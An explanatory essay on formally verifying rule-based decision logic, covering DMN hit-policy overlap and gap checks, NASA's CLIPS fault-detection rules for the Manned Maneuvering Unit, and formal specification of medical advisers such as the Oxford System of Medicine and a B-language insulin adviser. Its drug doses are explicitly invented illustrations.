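A patient aged 62 with a clearance of 55 matches both R1 and R4, which give different doses. The outcome depends on the table's hit policy, which a letter in the top left cell indicates. Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy* lists seven policies. With the definitions that Sparx Systems gives in a software manual, they would treat this patient as follows:

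| Hit policy | When several rules match | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Not allowed | Error |
| Any | Allowed if the outputs are equal | Error |
| Priority | Returns the output that ranks highest | Half dose, if the builder ranks lower doses first |
| First | Returns the match that comes first in the table | Full dose |
| Output order | Returns all matches, ranked by output | Half, then full, with the same ranking |
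| Rule order | Returns all matches, in table order | Full, then half |
| Collect | Returns all matches, in any order | Both doses |

Unique is the default hit policy. Red Hat, whose software runs DMN tables, describes First as common but "not considered good practice", because such tables give no clear overview of the decision logic. Their meaning also depends on the order of the rows. Moving R4 to the top of the dosing table would halve this patient's dose without changing any rule.

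*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) turns the hit policies into logical conditions that a program can check. Under Unique, no permitted input may match two rules. Under Any, all rules that match the same input must have the same output. Priority and First allow overlaps, but no rule may be masked, which happens when a single rule of higher priority covers all its cases, so that it never takes effect. If the builder has declared the table complete, every permitted input must also match at least one rule.

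The dosing table breaks the conditions for Unique and Any. Under First it has no masked rule, so a checker would not flag the overlaps, even though the overlapping rules still give different doses. The definition of masking is also rather narrow. If R4 covered only clearances of 60 to 70, R1 would set the dose for all of R4's patients under 65 and R2 for all the others. R4 would then never take effect, but it would not count as masked because neither R1 nor R2 covers it alone.

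### Rules as boxes

Calvanese and colleagues use geometry to find the overlaps and gaps. Each input column is a dimension, and a condition on it marks out an interval. A rule with two inputs is a rectangle, and a rule with three is a box. R1, for instance, is a rectangle with ages 18 to 64 along one side and clearances from 30 upwards along the other. The program can also handle categories by assigning each one its own interval. Two rules overlap if their intervals overlap in every column, and a gap is any region that no rule covers.

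To find gaps, the program sweeps a line along the first dimension and stops wherever a box begins or ends. Between two stops the line crosses the same boxes throughout, so the program can treat the whole strip at once. It then sweeps the next column, using only the boxes in that strip. In the dosing table, a sweep along the ages produces three strips:

- Ages 18 to 59: R3 covers clearances under 30 and R1 covers the rest.
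- Ages 60 to 64: R3 and R1 again cover everything, but R4 overlaps R1 from 50 to 70. These patients get both a full and a half dose.
- Ages 65 and over: R3 ends at 30 and R4 starts at 50, so patients with a clearance from 30 to under 50 get no answer. R2 starts at 60 and conflicts with R4 from there to 70.

The result depends on what kind of number each column holds. If ages are whole years, nobody falls between R1 and R2, but if the software calculates ages with decimals, a patient aged 64.5 with a clearance of 80 matches no rule.

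The 2016 program finds overlaps with a similar sweep. The program in a later version, *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN*, instead tests every pair of boxes, then collects the largest groups in which each rule overlaps all the others. The dosing table has two such groups, R1 with R4 and R2 with R4. Finding the groups takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice when few rules overlap.

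### Speed and length of the reports

For their experiments, Calvanese and colleagues took data on some 235,000 loans from the lending company LendingClub and trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade. Every path through a tree became a rule, which gave nine tables with no overlaps or gaps. The team then widened a condition in a tenth of the rules to create overlaps, and narrowed one in a tenth to create gaps. On one core of an ordinary processor, the checks took these times:

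| Input columns | Rules | Finding overlaps (seconds) | Finding gaps (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 499 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 998 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1,492 | 24.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 505 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1,506 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 502 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1,019 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 1,496 | 30.7 | 18.3 |

The search for overlaps took longer with three columns than with five because the planted errors made more rules overlap in the three-column tables. The times therefore depend on how faulty a table is as well as on its size. The random errors in machine-made tables may not resemble the mistakes people make.

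The team also wrote a program to reproduce the output of Signavio, a commercial DMN editor. For the largest table, the program listed 62,217 overlaps and 43,552 gaps, too many to work through by hand, while the team's own method listed 371 and 518. When three rules overlap, the Signavio format lists all three together and then each pair, sometimes several times.

### Solvers and random tests

Another way to check a table is with a constraint solver such as Z3, which determines whether any values satisfy all of a given set of conditions. Calvanese and colleagues object that a general solver returns only yes or no and does not identify the rules that overlap or the cases that lack a rule. This seems too strict, because a checker can query the solver about one pair of rules at a time. For R1 and R4, the solver can return an example of the overlap, such as age 62 and clearance 55. The checker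 can also query it for a patient who matches no rule. Each result is a single case, so the checker has to do more work to find the whole region, but solvers can handle conditions that compare two columns, such as a loan of more than five times the borrower's income. Such conditions do not form boxes. They also appear in company policies, where developers now use solvers on rules drawn from the text.

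Della Penna and Melatti (2025), in *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes*, used testing instead. Their program translates a business process and its DMN tables into Java, works out input ranges from the conditions, and runs the code on random inputs from those ranges. In two case studies, 1,000 runs took less than three minutes and reached 75 per cent of the steps in a shipping process and 87.5 per cent in a surgical one.

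Random tests would soon find the wide gap in the dosing table, but they are a poor way to find narrow ones. If R1 required a clearance above 30 and R3 still required one below 30, a 40-year-old with a clearance of exactly 30 would match no rule. Randomly generated decimals would almost never equal 30. A sweep finds the gap if the program records whether each interval includes its endpoints.

Corea, Kampik and Delfmann examined 5,668 DMN models from a Signavio collection and found at least one issue in 36.1 per cent of them. Missing rules were frequent, but the total also includes issues that would not lead to a wrong decision. Commercial checkers can miss errors. SAP's *Validation check in DMN tables are not identifying duplication errors* acknowledges that Signavio's check passed tables with duplicate rules as "Successfully Checked", although the errors appeared when users ran the tables.

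### A threshold with the wrong value

Changing R4 to apply from age 65 and to clearances from 30 to under 60 would remove every overlap and gap from the dosing table, so each adult would match exactly one rule. The edit is plausible because R4's current limits may be a mistake. But it would also give a full dose to patients aged 60 to 64 with a clearance of 50 to 70, and half may be the intended dose. A doctor has to decide which dose these patients should get.

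Suppose the drug is unsafe below a clearance of 45, so the 30 in R1, R3 and the new R4 is wrong. The repaired table still passes every check, even though it gives a full dose to a 40-year-old with a clearance of 35. It would also pass with 45 or 10 in all three rules. A checker would report a problem only if the thresholds disagreed, for example if someone corrected R3 to 45 but not R1 or R4.

The checker can catch the wrong number only if it has a second statement of what the doctors want. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) applies this idea to SCR. It compares a description of how a system operates with a separate list of properties the system must have, and reports any discrepancies. For the invented drug, one property could be that nobody with a clearance under 45 receives it, and the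 40-year-old would then be a counterexample. This works only if the two statements come from independent sources. If whoever writes the property copies the 30 from the table, the two will match and the checker will miss the mistake.

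## NASA's fault-detection rules for the Manned Maneuvering Unit

Reordering the rows of a DMN table changes the result only under certain hit policies, and a letter in the table shows which policy applies. In many expert systems the effect of order is harder to see, because each rule that fires can add or delete facts and so change which rules apply next. This dependence on order caused trouble for a program that NASA was considering for the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a propulsion backpack for astronauts.

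The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 small nitrogen thrusters that let an astronaut fly freely outside a spacecraft. If its electronics failed, the pilot had to find the fault by hand. Engineers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas wrote a prototype expert system to automate this, as a trial of the technology in a critical task. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, used the prototype to try out methods of specification and proof. The prototype suited them because nobody had tested it exhaustively, so it probably still contained faults.

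### The backpack and its 104 rules

The backpack had two duplicate systems, A and B, each with its own control unit, gas tank and twelve thrusters. The control units turned the pilot's hand-controller commands into signals that opened particular thruster valves. In primary mode the two units shared this work. In backup mode one unit alone controlled every thruster that still operated.

The program compared each unit's signals with those expected for the pilot's command. If they differed in primary mode, it followed a fixed procedure:

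1. Mark the unit as suspect.
2. Test both units in backup mode, starting with the suspect one.
3. If both pass, use the one that was not suspect. If only one passes, use that one. If neither passes, call for help.

Of the program's 104 rules, 73 held the correct thruster settings for each command and mode. Another 14 carried out the recovery procedure, 7 tested the tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages and ran the demonstration.

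### The match, select and fire cycle

The engineers wrote the rules in CLIPS, a forward-chaining language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. A CLIPS program keeps the current facts in a store called working memory. The engine then repeats three steps until no rule applies or a rule tells it to halt:

1. Match: find every rule whose conditions hold in working memory.
2. Select: choose one of these rules.
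3. Fire: carry out the rule's actions, which may add facts or delete them.

For the second step, CLIPS first compares the rules by salience, a whole number the programmer sets as a rule's priority. Among rules of equal salience, those enabled by the newest facts come first. A rule that has just fired cannot fire again until the facts behind it change, which prevents the engine from repeating it forever. If several rules are still tied, the CLIPS manuals do not guarantee which one fires first.

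Two small rules are enough to make the choice matter. Suppose working memory contains the facts "untested" and "wrong signals" about a control unit, and the program has these rules:

- Rule 1: if the unit is untested and its signals are wrong, delete "untested" and add "faulty".
- Rule 2: if the unit is untested, delete "untested" and add "sound".

Both rules match. If Rule 1 fires first, the program concludes that the unit is faulty, and Rule 2 no longer applies. If Rule 2 fires first, the program concludes that the same unit is sound. Read purely as logic, the rules mean that every untested unit is sound and that an untested unit with wrong signals is faulty. This unit would then be both sound and faulty, although no run of the program reaches both conclusions.

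The programmer can get the right answer by giving Rule 1 a higher salience. Adding the condition "the signals are not wrong" to Rule 2 is safer, because the rules then give the same answer in any order.

### Specifying an expert system by constraints or by a model

Proving that rules are correct requires a specification of what they should achieve. In *Formal verification of AI software*, Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) identified two ways to write such a specification, each for a different class of expert system.

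The first, constraint satisfaction, suits tasks with many acceptable answers. The specification lists the conditions that every answer must meet. For R1, a program that configures computers, the conditions might be that every circuit board has a slot and that the boards together draw no more power than the supply can deliver. A second program can then check any answer against these conditions.

Model inversion suits diagnosis. A model of a device predicts its outputs from its inputs, on the assumption that certain parts are working. Diagnosis reverses this, since it starts from the observed outputs and looks for assumptions that would explain them. For the backpack, Rushby and Crow describe each control unit as a function of six inputs. These are the commands for moving, for turning and from the gyroscopes, the unit's mode, and whether automatic attitude hold and the gyroscopes are on. Attitude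 hold keeps the astronaut from rotating. One value of the function for unit A is:

CEA(none, positive pitch, none, primary, off, off) = {B1, F3}

CEA stands for control electronics assembly, and B1 and F3 are the two thrusters that should fire. If only B1 is on, this contradicts the assumption that unit A is working in primary mode, so the program should declare the unit faulty in that mode.

Any such model simplifies the device, so Rushby and Crow set two conditions for using one. The program must detect every real fault the model can represent, and every fault it reports must be real. They thought the backpack model met the first condition but was weak on the second. It allowed only one command at a time, while the real unit accepted several. Attitude hold could also fire the thrusters in pulses of about a hundredth of a second, three times a second. If the control unit produced the pulses,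 a program checking between two of them would find every thruster off and report a fault. The example shows how a simplified model can cause a program to report normal operation as a failure, although this false alarm could not occur in the real backpack, which had no place to take the measurement the model assumed.

### Proofs that hold for any firing order

The next task is to relate the rules to the specification. This requires a semantics, an exact account of what a program in the rule language does. Rushby and Crow describe working memory as a set of facts, W. Leaving out variables, each rule k has four sets of facts: those that must be present (P), those that must be absent (N), those it deletes (R) and those it adds (A). The rule applies when

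P ⊆ W and N ∩ W = ∅,

that is, when W contains everything in P and nothing in N. Firing it turns W into

(W − R) ∪ A,

which is W without the deleted facts and with the new ones.

Selection is much harder to describe because it depends on which rules have already fired and when each fact arrived. A full description would have to model the core of the CLIPS engine. Rushby and Whitehurst had therefore proposed an approximate semantics, which describes some aspects of the language exactly and leaves others open. Rushby and Crow leave open which matching rule the engine selects, so anything they can prove holds whichever rule CLIPS selects.

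This is enough to prove an invariant, a condition that holds at every stage of a run. As with the grocery bags, the proof shows that the condition is true at the start and that no rule can make it false. In the two-rule example, the invariant could be that working memory contains exactly one of the facts "untested", "sound" and "faulty". At the start it contains only "untested". Each rule applies only when "untested" is present, deletes it and adds one of the other two, so the number stays at one.

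The same method can prove a transition property, which compares working memory before and after a single firing. For example, no firing can restore "untested" once it is gone. To prove that the program stops, the analyst looks for a quantity that falls with every firing and cannot fall forever. The number of untested units meets this condition because each firing reduces it by one.

But the method cannot prove that a unit with wrong signals ends up marked as faulty, because that happens only if Rule 1 fires first. Rushby and Crow call this kind of proof weak verification because it can establish certain safety properties but usually not the exact result a program computes.

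Rushby and Whitehurst had also suggested a way to test whether firing order affects the result. A set of rules is confluent if different choices along the way can still lead to the same end. Mathematicians have a standard test for this in systems that simplify formulas by replacing one expression with another. Rushby and Crow show that it fails for rules with negative conditions. Their example has four rules:

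- replace A with B
- replace A with C
- replace B with D
- replace C with D, unless E is present

The test checks cases where two rules can replace the same fact, which here is only A. The rules pass because replacing A with either B or C leads to D. But if the starting facts are A and E, choosing B leads to D and E, while choosing C leaves C and E because E prevents the last rule from firing. Priorities cause the same problem.

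### What the program was supposed to do

Rushby and Crow began with four requirements for any program that detects and recovers from faults. The program must detect every fault of a stated class, and it must not report faults that do not exist. Recovery must leave the equipment working, or at least safe, and neither testing nor recovery may ever put it into an unsafe state.

The last requirement revealed a weakness in the procedure. The program always tested the suspect unit in backup mode before trying the other unit. This order would make sense if a unit that had failed in primary mode might well work in backup mode. But if that were usually so, the backpack should have withstood two failures, and according to its documentation, it was guaranteed to keep operating after only one. Rushby and Crow inferred that the suspect unit would almost certainly fail again, and that during the test it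 could fire the wrong thrusters with the pilot attached. They thought it safer to switch to the other unit and try the suspect one only if that failed too.

Even so, they used the procedure in the code as the specification for their proof, because nothing else stated precisely what the prototype was meant to do. A specification drawn from the code can help find steps that the program carries out in the wrong order, but not flaws in the procedure itself, which were a matter for validation.

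### Why the proof failed

The procedure has so few steps that their order was the main property left to prove. Rushby and Crow drew the procedure as a diagram of states, such as "testing unit B in backup mode" and "unit B passed", and tried to show that the rules moved the program only along the diagram's arrows. The program represented each state by a combination of facts, such as "unit B suspect", "side A off" and "side B on". The proof would have been fairly easy if each rule had instead named the current state and the next one.

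They could not work out from the rules why the program behaved correctly. When a unit failed in primary mode, one rule switched off the other side so that the suspect unit would run in backup mode. This enabled both the rules that tested the suspect unit and the rule that declared it good. Each test rule fired only if the thruster signals were wrong for a particular command. No rule recorded that a unit had passed its test. The program treated a unit as good if none of the test rules fired, so those rules had to have the chance to fire before the rule that declared the unit good.

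Neither the rules' conditions nor their priorities enforced this order. Experiments showed that it arose because, when rules were otherwise tied, this version of CLIPS usually favoured those that came earlier in the file, and the test rules happened to come first.

In one experiment, Rushby and Crow ran the program on a case where unit A was faulty in both modes. With the rules in their original order, the program suspected unit A, tested it and found it bad. They then moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules but left the rules themselves unchanged. The program again suspected unit A, but declared it good without testing it.

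The proof had to fail because the property was false for some firing orders that the CLIPS manuals allowed. The program usually worked, but it could have broken if CLIPS was updated or an engineer reordered the rules in the file. Rushby and Crow did not think the programmers had been unreasonable to rely on the file order, since their experience with CLIPS would never have contradicted that assumption.

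### What static checks and tests found

Rushby and Crow found other errors without a proof, by reading the code, searching it with a text editor and running a checking program supplied for CLIPS. These were the kinds of anomaly that the ONCOCIN checker's successors looked for. One rule added the fact "checking thruster" where it should have added "checking thrusters". The fault-detection program recorded four kinds of failure that no rule used. Four rules for gyroscope commands required attitude hold to be off, while all the other gyroscope rules required it to be on.

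For testing, they divided the possible inputs into eleven groups, so that the program should handle all the cases in a group correctly or none of them. They generated thousands of cases, with random combinations of active thrusters, and covered seven groups intensively. The other four got only a few cases each, mostly because the rules for unit B mirror those for unit A. The program failed in four groups:

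- With no command at all, it went into an infinite loop. If a thruster was firing by itself, the program would not report it.
- With several commands at once, it reported that everything was working without testing anything.
- In two groups where the suspect unit passed its backup test, it announced a joint failure before it had tested the other unit. It then recovered correctly.

The second failure is the most serious because it would falsely reassure the pilot. In one test, the pilot commanded a pitch and a movement along another axis at the same time, and one of the side A thrusters that should have fired was off. No rule covered this combination, so the program found nothing wrong and reported that both sides were on.

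The program passed in the groups where both units or only the suspect one failed in backup mode. The tests did not reveal the dependence on file order, and could hardly have done so, because every run used the same rules in the same order on the same version of CLIPS. Rushby and Crow therefore recommended a test mode for CLIPS that would fire tied rules in random order.

A graph of the rules that could fire one after another during the recovery of unit A contained four paths that matched real outcomes and eight that could never occur. Each impossible path could indicate an error. Two of them existed only because the program stored "unit A good" and "unit A failed" as separate facts, when a single fact and its negation would have been enough.

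### How such rules should be written

Rushby and Crow called it "a dangerous delusion" that people can understand such rules without considering how the engine runs them. If the order of two rules matters, the programmer should enforce it with salience, as the CLIPS manuals advise, and never rely on their position in the file. The program should also check that its assumptions hold. For example, a program that can handle only a single command must report when it receives two.

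The prototype already used eight salience levels, enough to trigger a warning from the checking program, and a proper repair using salience would have needed more. Recording the state of the procedure explicitly would have made the rules much easier to verify. A rule could then move the procedure from "testing unit B" to "unit B passed" only if the signals were correct, just as the extra condition repairs Rule 2 in the small example.

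Rushby and Crow preferred not to use rules at all for this task. The program followed a fixed sequence of steps and looked up the correct settings in what was really a table. CLIPS had no procedures that the programmer could reuse with different inputs, so the table became dozens of nearly identical rules. Changing the thruster assignments would have meant editing a large share of them. Their version in BASIC, a simple conventional language, took about 100 lines. The corresponding 97 CLIPS rules took 1,467 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. The comparison somewhat favors BASIC, because they had not checked their version for every command.

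They recommended that NASA review every rule-based program intended for critical use and consider rewriting it conventionally if it didn't need rules. One small prototype is weak support for such a broad recommendation, and they admitted that the prototype was an unfortunate choice of application for CLIPS. Rules suit problems in which the order of firing hardly matters. But the argument against relying on undocumented order holds whether or not the prototype was typical, since programmers can make the same mistake in any language that doesn't specify how ties are broken.

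### Rules and rule language as axioms

Rushby and Crow had based their account of CLIPS on work by their colleagues Mark Stickel and Richard Waldinger. Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, took the approach further and turned the whole question into one for a theorem prover. Their axioms cover the rules, the operation of the rule language and the subject the rules are about. Each question about the program then becomes a conjecture, a statement to prove from these axioms. Three of their conjectures can be illustrated with the two-rule example:

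- Termination: every run eventually stops. This is true, because whichever rule fires deletes the only "untested" fact.
- Unreachability: no run reaches a particular state, such as a unit with wrong signals that the program has marked as sound. This is false if Rule 2 may fire first. With the extra condition in Rule 2, it becomes true.
- Consistency: no run produces facts that exclude one another. This is true if the excluded pair is "sound" and "faulty", because a run adds only one of them.

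In a conference paper with the same title, Waldinger and Stickel (1991) also used conjectures to generate test cases. Their method covers rules that delete facts from working memory, whereas KB-Reducer gives fully meaningful results only if conclusions are never withdrawn.

The axioms already describe how the rule language operates, so an analyst could in principle add one stating that Rule 1 always fires before Rule 2. A prover could then show that a unit with wrong signals never ends up classified as sound. But the proof would be only as reliable as the added axiom. That axiom would be justified if Rule 1 had higher salience, but not if the order depended only on the rules' position in the file, because a later version of CLIPS might treat ties differently.

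The method also helps when no specification exists. Waldinger and Stickel build one gradually by trying to prove a series of conjectures. In the two-rule example, an analyst might first conjecture that the rules never mark a unit with wrong signals as sound. The failed proof would lead to the run in which Rule 2 fires first, and the analyst would then have to decide whether to change the rule or state the required order. Either choice would make explicit something the original programmer had left unstated. Waldinger and Stickel suggest that the finished specification could be the basis for rewriting the system in conventional software, which Rushby and Crow wanted NASA to consider.

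### Logic and model checking

Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, repeat an earlier verdict that constructing an exact semantics for most rule languages was "a hopeless task". The verdict covered both a purely logical semantics and one in the style of the computer scientist Tony Hoare, which defines each step of a program by the conditions that hold before and after it. The invariant proofs above borrow part of Hoare's method. Zhang and Luqi chose to approximate the logical semantics by treating each rule as a logical implication and asking whether all the rules and facts can be true together.

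Zhang and Luqi's worked example contains the same kind of conflict as Rushby's four rules, because A leads to D and B leads to not-D. The knowledge base has only what they call temporary consistency, which lasts until working memory holds all the facts behind both A and B.

They also explain that, when the program runs, such a contradiction makes the result depend on the order in which the rules fire. In the languages they consider, the conclusion "not D" deletes D from working memory, and has no effect if D is absent. If the rule for D fires first, the program adds D and then deletes it. If the rule for not-D fires first, there is nothing to delete, and D remains at the end.

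The logical approximation works less well for programs that deliberately change their facts, such as the backpack's. Zhang and Luqi's formal definition of consistency combines the legitimate facts from every stage of a run into one set, and requires an interpretation that makes both these facts and the rules true. In the backpack's program, "side A on" and "side A off" are both legitimate, but at different stages. If a constraint makes them mutually exclusive, no interpretation can satisfy the combined set, even though the program never holds both facts at once.

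Model checking avoids this because it examines each state separately. Ksystra, Triantafyllou and Stefaneas propose a method for reactive rules, which respond to events, and illustrate it with an online shop. They write the rules in CafeOBJ, a formal specification language in which rewriting rules describe how a system changes, so they can look for structural errors and verify safety properties in the same framework.

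Rushby and Crow had suggested that rules like these might need an analysis of all the facts that could ever occur in working memory. For the backpack, these facts are limited. Its 24 thrusters, each on or off, allow 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations for each command, and a modern model checker could cover them all. It could also follow every choice among tied rules, and would soon find a run in which the program declares a faulty unit good without testing it. The model would have to leave those choices open, because if it copied the file order that the CLIPS version of the time used to break ties, the checker would miss the fault.

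## Medical advice systems written as formal specifications

Rushby and Crow could specify exactly which thrusters the backpack should fire for each command, because engineers had designed that behavior. There is no comparable list of right answers for a general practitioner's patients, so anyone specifying a program that advises the doctor must first decide what makes advice good.

Decision theory offers an exact definition. For each treatment, list the possible outcomes and give each a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The best treatment is the one with the highest expected utility:

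EU(treatment) = Σ P(outcome | treatment) × U(outcome)

Suppose a drug cures 80 patients in 100 and leaves the others ill, while an operation cures 90, leaves 9 ill and kills 1. If a cure counts as 1, continued illness as 0 and death as −D, the drug's average score is 0.8 and the operation's is 0.9 − 0.01D. Somebody has to choose D, and the operation is the better advice only if D is less than 10.

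Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, doubt that general medicine can supply the probabilities and utilities needed to calculate expected utility. The literature usually calls a symptom "common" or "typical" without giving a frequency, and it can take years to collect enough cases of rare conditions. Figures collected at one clinic may also be wrong for patients at another kind of clinic. Utilities are even harder to obtain, because a patient may like a drug for being cheap and painless and surgery for succeeding more often, and any formula that combines these reasons into one number is open to dispute. Fox and Krause acknowledge that many specialists still consider expected utility the only correct approach. They are also dissatisfied with expert systems, whose builders had no general theory of decisions and so no clear standard for judging whether a program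 was sound.

### What the Oxford System of Medicine could specify

Fox and Krause both worked on the Oxford System of Medicine (OSM), a program to support general practitioners in their routine work. *Diagnostic support in the Oxford System of Medicine* (O'Neil, Fox and Glowinski, 1988) reports that the project started in 1985 with the aim of producing a working specification. O'Neil and colleagues thought its feasibility depended on whether general practitioners would accept the system and whether the team could acquire, verify and maintain the knowledge base. *Can we formally specify a medical decision support system?* (Krause, Fox and colleagues, 1993) lists the system's tasks as diagnosis, tests, treatment plans, prescriptions, screening, risk assessment and referral to specialists.

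Krause and colleagues' formal model deals mainly with the static part of the knowledge base, meaning the types of object it contains and the relations between them. They used Z, a specification language built on set theory, according to *Formal Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (van Harmelen and Fensel, 1995). Such a model might require that "treats" always links a drug to a disease. A checker could then reject an entry in which a disease treats a drug, but it would miss an entry that names the wrong drug.

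The relations themselves also need exact properties. As Lucas (1995) explains in *Logic engineering in medicine*, OSM represents causes with a predicate, Causes(x, y), and a rule for chains of causes:

Causes(x, z) ∧ Causes(z, y) → Causes(x, y)

When the link from infection to fever is written with the predicate, nothing follows from the absence of fever until another rule gives it a meaning. If "infection → fever" were written as an ordinary implication, it would follow in standard logic that anyone without a fever has no infection, which doctors would not accept.

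DILEMMA, a later system that Fox also worked on, shows how builders can specify rules for using medical facts separately from the facts themselves. One of its general rules proposes candidates for a decision, based on the current task, the finding under consideration, and the relation that the task uses. If the task is diagnosis, the finding is a poor blood supply to the heart, and the relation is "causes", the rule looks up what that finding causes. The knowledge base contains the fact that it causes heart attacks, so the rule proposes a heart attack. Rules of the same form handle treatment and prognosis, and none of them mentions a particular disease.

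### When to stop weighing the arguments

Fox and Krause also specified a procedure for making decisions. A decision is necessary when a goal has more than one possible solution, which they call a dilemma. The program then collects arguments for and against each option. They define an argument as follows, where ∪ means "together with" and ⊢ means "is enough to prove":

Theory ∪ Data ⊢ (Proposition, Grounds)

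The theory is general medical knowledge, the data describe the patient, and the proposition might be that an ulcer is a possible diagnosis. The program stores the grounds, the reasons used in the proof, so that a doctor can inspect them. Each proof is a further reason for or against an option, whereas in ordinary logic a second proof of the same proposition is redundant. The program can therefore hold arguments on both sides without creating a contradiction.

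Their example is a young patient, Fred Smith, who has lost weight and has stomach pain after meals. Gastric cancer and gastric ulcer could both explain this. His youth counts against both and in favour of a duodenal ulcer, and his normal appetite counts against cancer. The simplest way to compare the options is to calculate what share of the arguments about each one is in its favour. If each symptom counts as one argument, the result is:

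| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric cancer | Pain, weight loss | Youth, normal appetite | 2 of 4 |
| Gastric ulcer | Pain, weight loss | Youth | 2 of 3 |
| Duodenal ulcer | Youth | None | 1 of 1 |

Duodenal ulcer ranks first because of a single argument unrelated to Fred's symptoms. In the example, the program suspends the decision until he has an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. The result is negative, so the program concludes that he has no organic disease and prescribes antacids.

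Fox and Krause cite several studies in which giving every argument the same weight made little difference. In one, a program using probabilities and a program using only qualitative rules each chose among five digestive conditions, and both diagnosed about 70 per cent of patients correctly. In a gynaecology study, the two approaches differed only when the diagnosis was rare, which may be when a doctor most needs help.

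The hardest part to specify was when the program has enough evidence to decide. Fox and Krause suggest several possible criteria. The program could wait until no further information would change the order of the options, or accept only a diagnosis that explains every symptom. It could also stop trying to distinguish two kinds of ulcer if the same drugs treat both. But they call the question poorly understood and concede that there may be no general answer. Their specification therefore defines the inputs and outputs of the decision function, but not how it decides. An analyst could prove that the function always returns either one of the options or "open", meaning no decision yet, but whether it stops at the right moment is a medical question.

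Lucas points out that logic cannot supply correct medical content. He describes how Moser and Adlassnig gave exact logical meanings to the relations in CADIAG-1/BIN, an expert system for internal medicine, and so found some subtle inconsistencies. One relation means that a finding is both necessary and sufficient for a disease. Lucas's example links Kayser-Fleischer rings, brown rings around the cornea, to a liver disease called primary biliary cirrhosis. Under the logical definition, this means that everyone with the rings has the disease and everyone with the disease has the rings. But doctors know the rings chiefly as a sign of Wilson's disease, and most patients with primary biliary cirrhosis do not have them. A consistency checker would flag this entry only if another entry contradicted it.

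Accuracy therefore requires separate evidence. In *The Formal Design and Evaluation of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, Todd and Stamper used Z to specify several programs for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, and ran experiments to measure how much the choice of method affected the programs' accuracy.

### An insulin adviser in B

Advice on a single drug is easier to specify than advice on everything a general practitioner does. *Development and evaluation of an intelligent handheld insulin dose advisor* (Poerschke, 2004) describes work on a program for patients with type 1 diabetes. The original version, POIRO, ran on a palmtop computer and helped patients decide how much insulin to inject. Poerschke specified it in the B language because such systems are complex and a mistake can endanger the patient.

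B describes a system as an abstract machine. The machine has a state, which consists of the values it stores, and an invariant, as in Rushby and Crow's method. Operations change the state. An operation can have a precondition, which must be true before anyone uses it. The following machine is far simpler than POIRO and is only an illustration. It stores a dose of insulin in whole units and adjusts it after each blood glucose reading, in millimoles per litre:

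```
MACHINE      DoseAdviser
VARIABLES    dose
INVARIANT    dose ∈ 0..20
INITIALISATION  dose := 10
OPERATIONS
  review(glucose) =
    PRE glucose ∈ 1..30 THEN
      IF glucose < 4 THEN dose := max({0, dose - 2})
      ELSIF glucose > 10 THEN dose := dose + 2
      END
    END
END
```

The dose starts at 10 units and must stay between 0 and 20. If a reading is below 4, the machine lowers the dose by 2 units, but never below zero. If the reading is above 10, it raises the dose by 2 units. Otherwise the dose stays the same. The operation accepts only readings from 1 to 30.

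As before, the proof covers the starting state and then each possible change. For an invariant I and an operation with precondition P and action S, the second part is

I ∧ P ⇒ [S] I

where [S] I means that I is certain to hold after S. The starting dose of 10 is within the limits, and lowering the dose cannot break them. But the proof fails for readings above 10. If the dose is already 19 or 20 units, raising it gives 21 or 22. The repair is to replace dose + 2 with min({20, dose + 2}).

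The repaired machine passes, but so would a dangerous variant with the two adjustments swapped, which would raise the dose after a low reading and lower it after a high one. The dose would still stay between 0 and 20, and every proof would succeed. But insulin lowers blood glucose, so a patient whose glucose was already low would get advice that could make it fall further.

To catch this mistake, the specification needs a condition on how the dose may change. In B, the analyst can write a more abstract machine that, for a reading below 4, allows any dose no higher than the old one. The analyst must then prove that the detailed machine refines the abstract one, meaning that it does only what the abstract machine allows. This proof fails for the swapped version. Developers can keep refining the machine until a tool can translate it into program code.

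POIRO was already written in C and C++ when Poerschke and her colleagues specified it in B. They compared the specification with the code and concluded that B was a practical way to specify and document such a system. A comparison can reveal differences, but unlike a chain of refinements, it doesn't prove that the code follows the specification. As with the backpack, a specification written after the program may also repeat the program's mistakes.

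Researchers at the same university continued this work. In *Towards a Formal Model of Type 1 Diabetes for Artificial Intelligence*, Brown, Martin and colleagues suggest that formal models could help a team from different disciplines agree on exactly what a system must do. Brown (2015) built an insulin adviser that learns from its results and used formal methods to help keep its actions within fixed constraints.

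### Languages for describing expertise

B and Z are general languages for specifying software, but in the early 1990s many researchers thought knowledge-based systems needed languages of their own. Most of the European work started from KADS, a method for describing an expert's knowledge and reasoning in diagrams and prose before anyone writes a program. KADS provided standard reasoning steps for builders to reuse, but its prose definitions were loose. Van Harmelen and Fensel report that Manfred Aben looked at nine papers that used the same KADS step and found that only one used it as originally defined. In some of the others, the step had a different number of inputs.

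The new languages were meant to fix such definitions. Van Harmelen and Fensel compare ten that could express KADS models:

| Language | Origin | Can a computer run it? | Formal semantics | Active in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMOS | GMD, Bonn | Yes | No | No |
| MODEL-K | GMD, Bonn | Yes | No | No |
| MoMo | GMD, Bonn | Yes | No | Yes |
| FORKADS | IBM, Heidelberg | Yes | Partial | No |
| KARL | University of Karlsruhe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
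| (ML)² | University of Amsterdam | No | Yes | Yes |
| QIL | University of Nottingham | No | Yes | Yes |
| KBSSF | PTT Labs, Netherlands | No | Yes | No |
| TFL | University of Paris-Sud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
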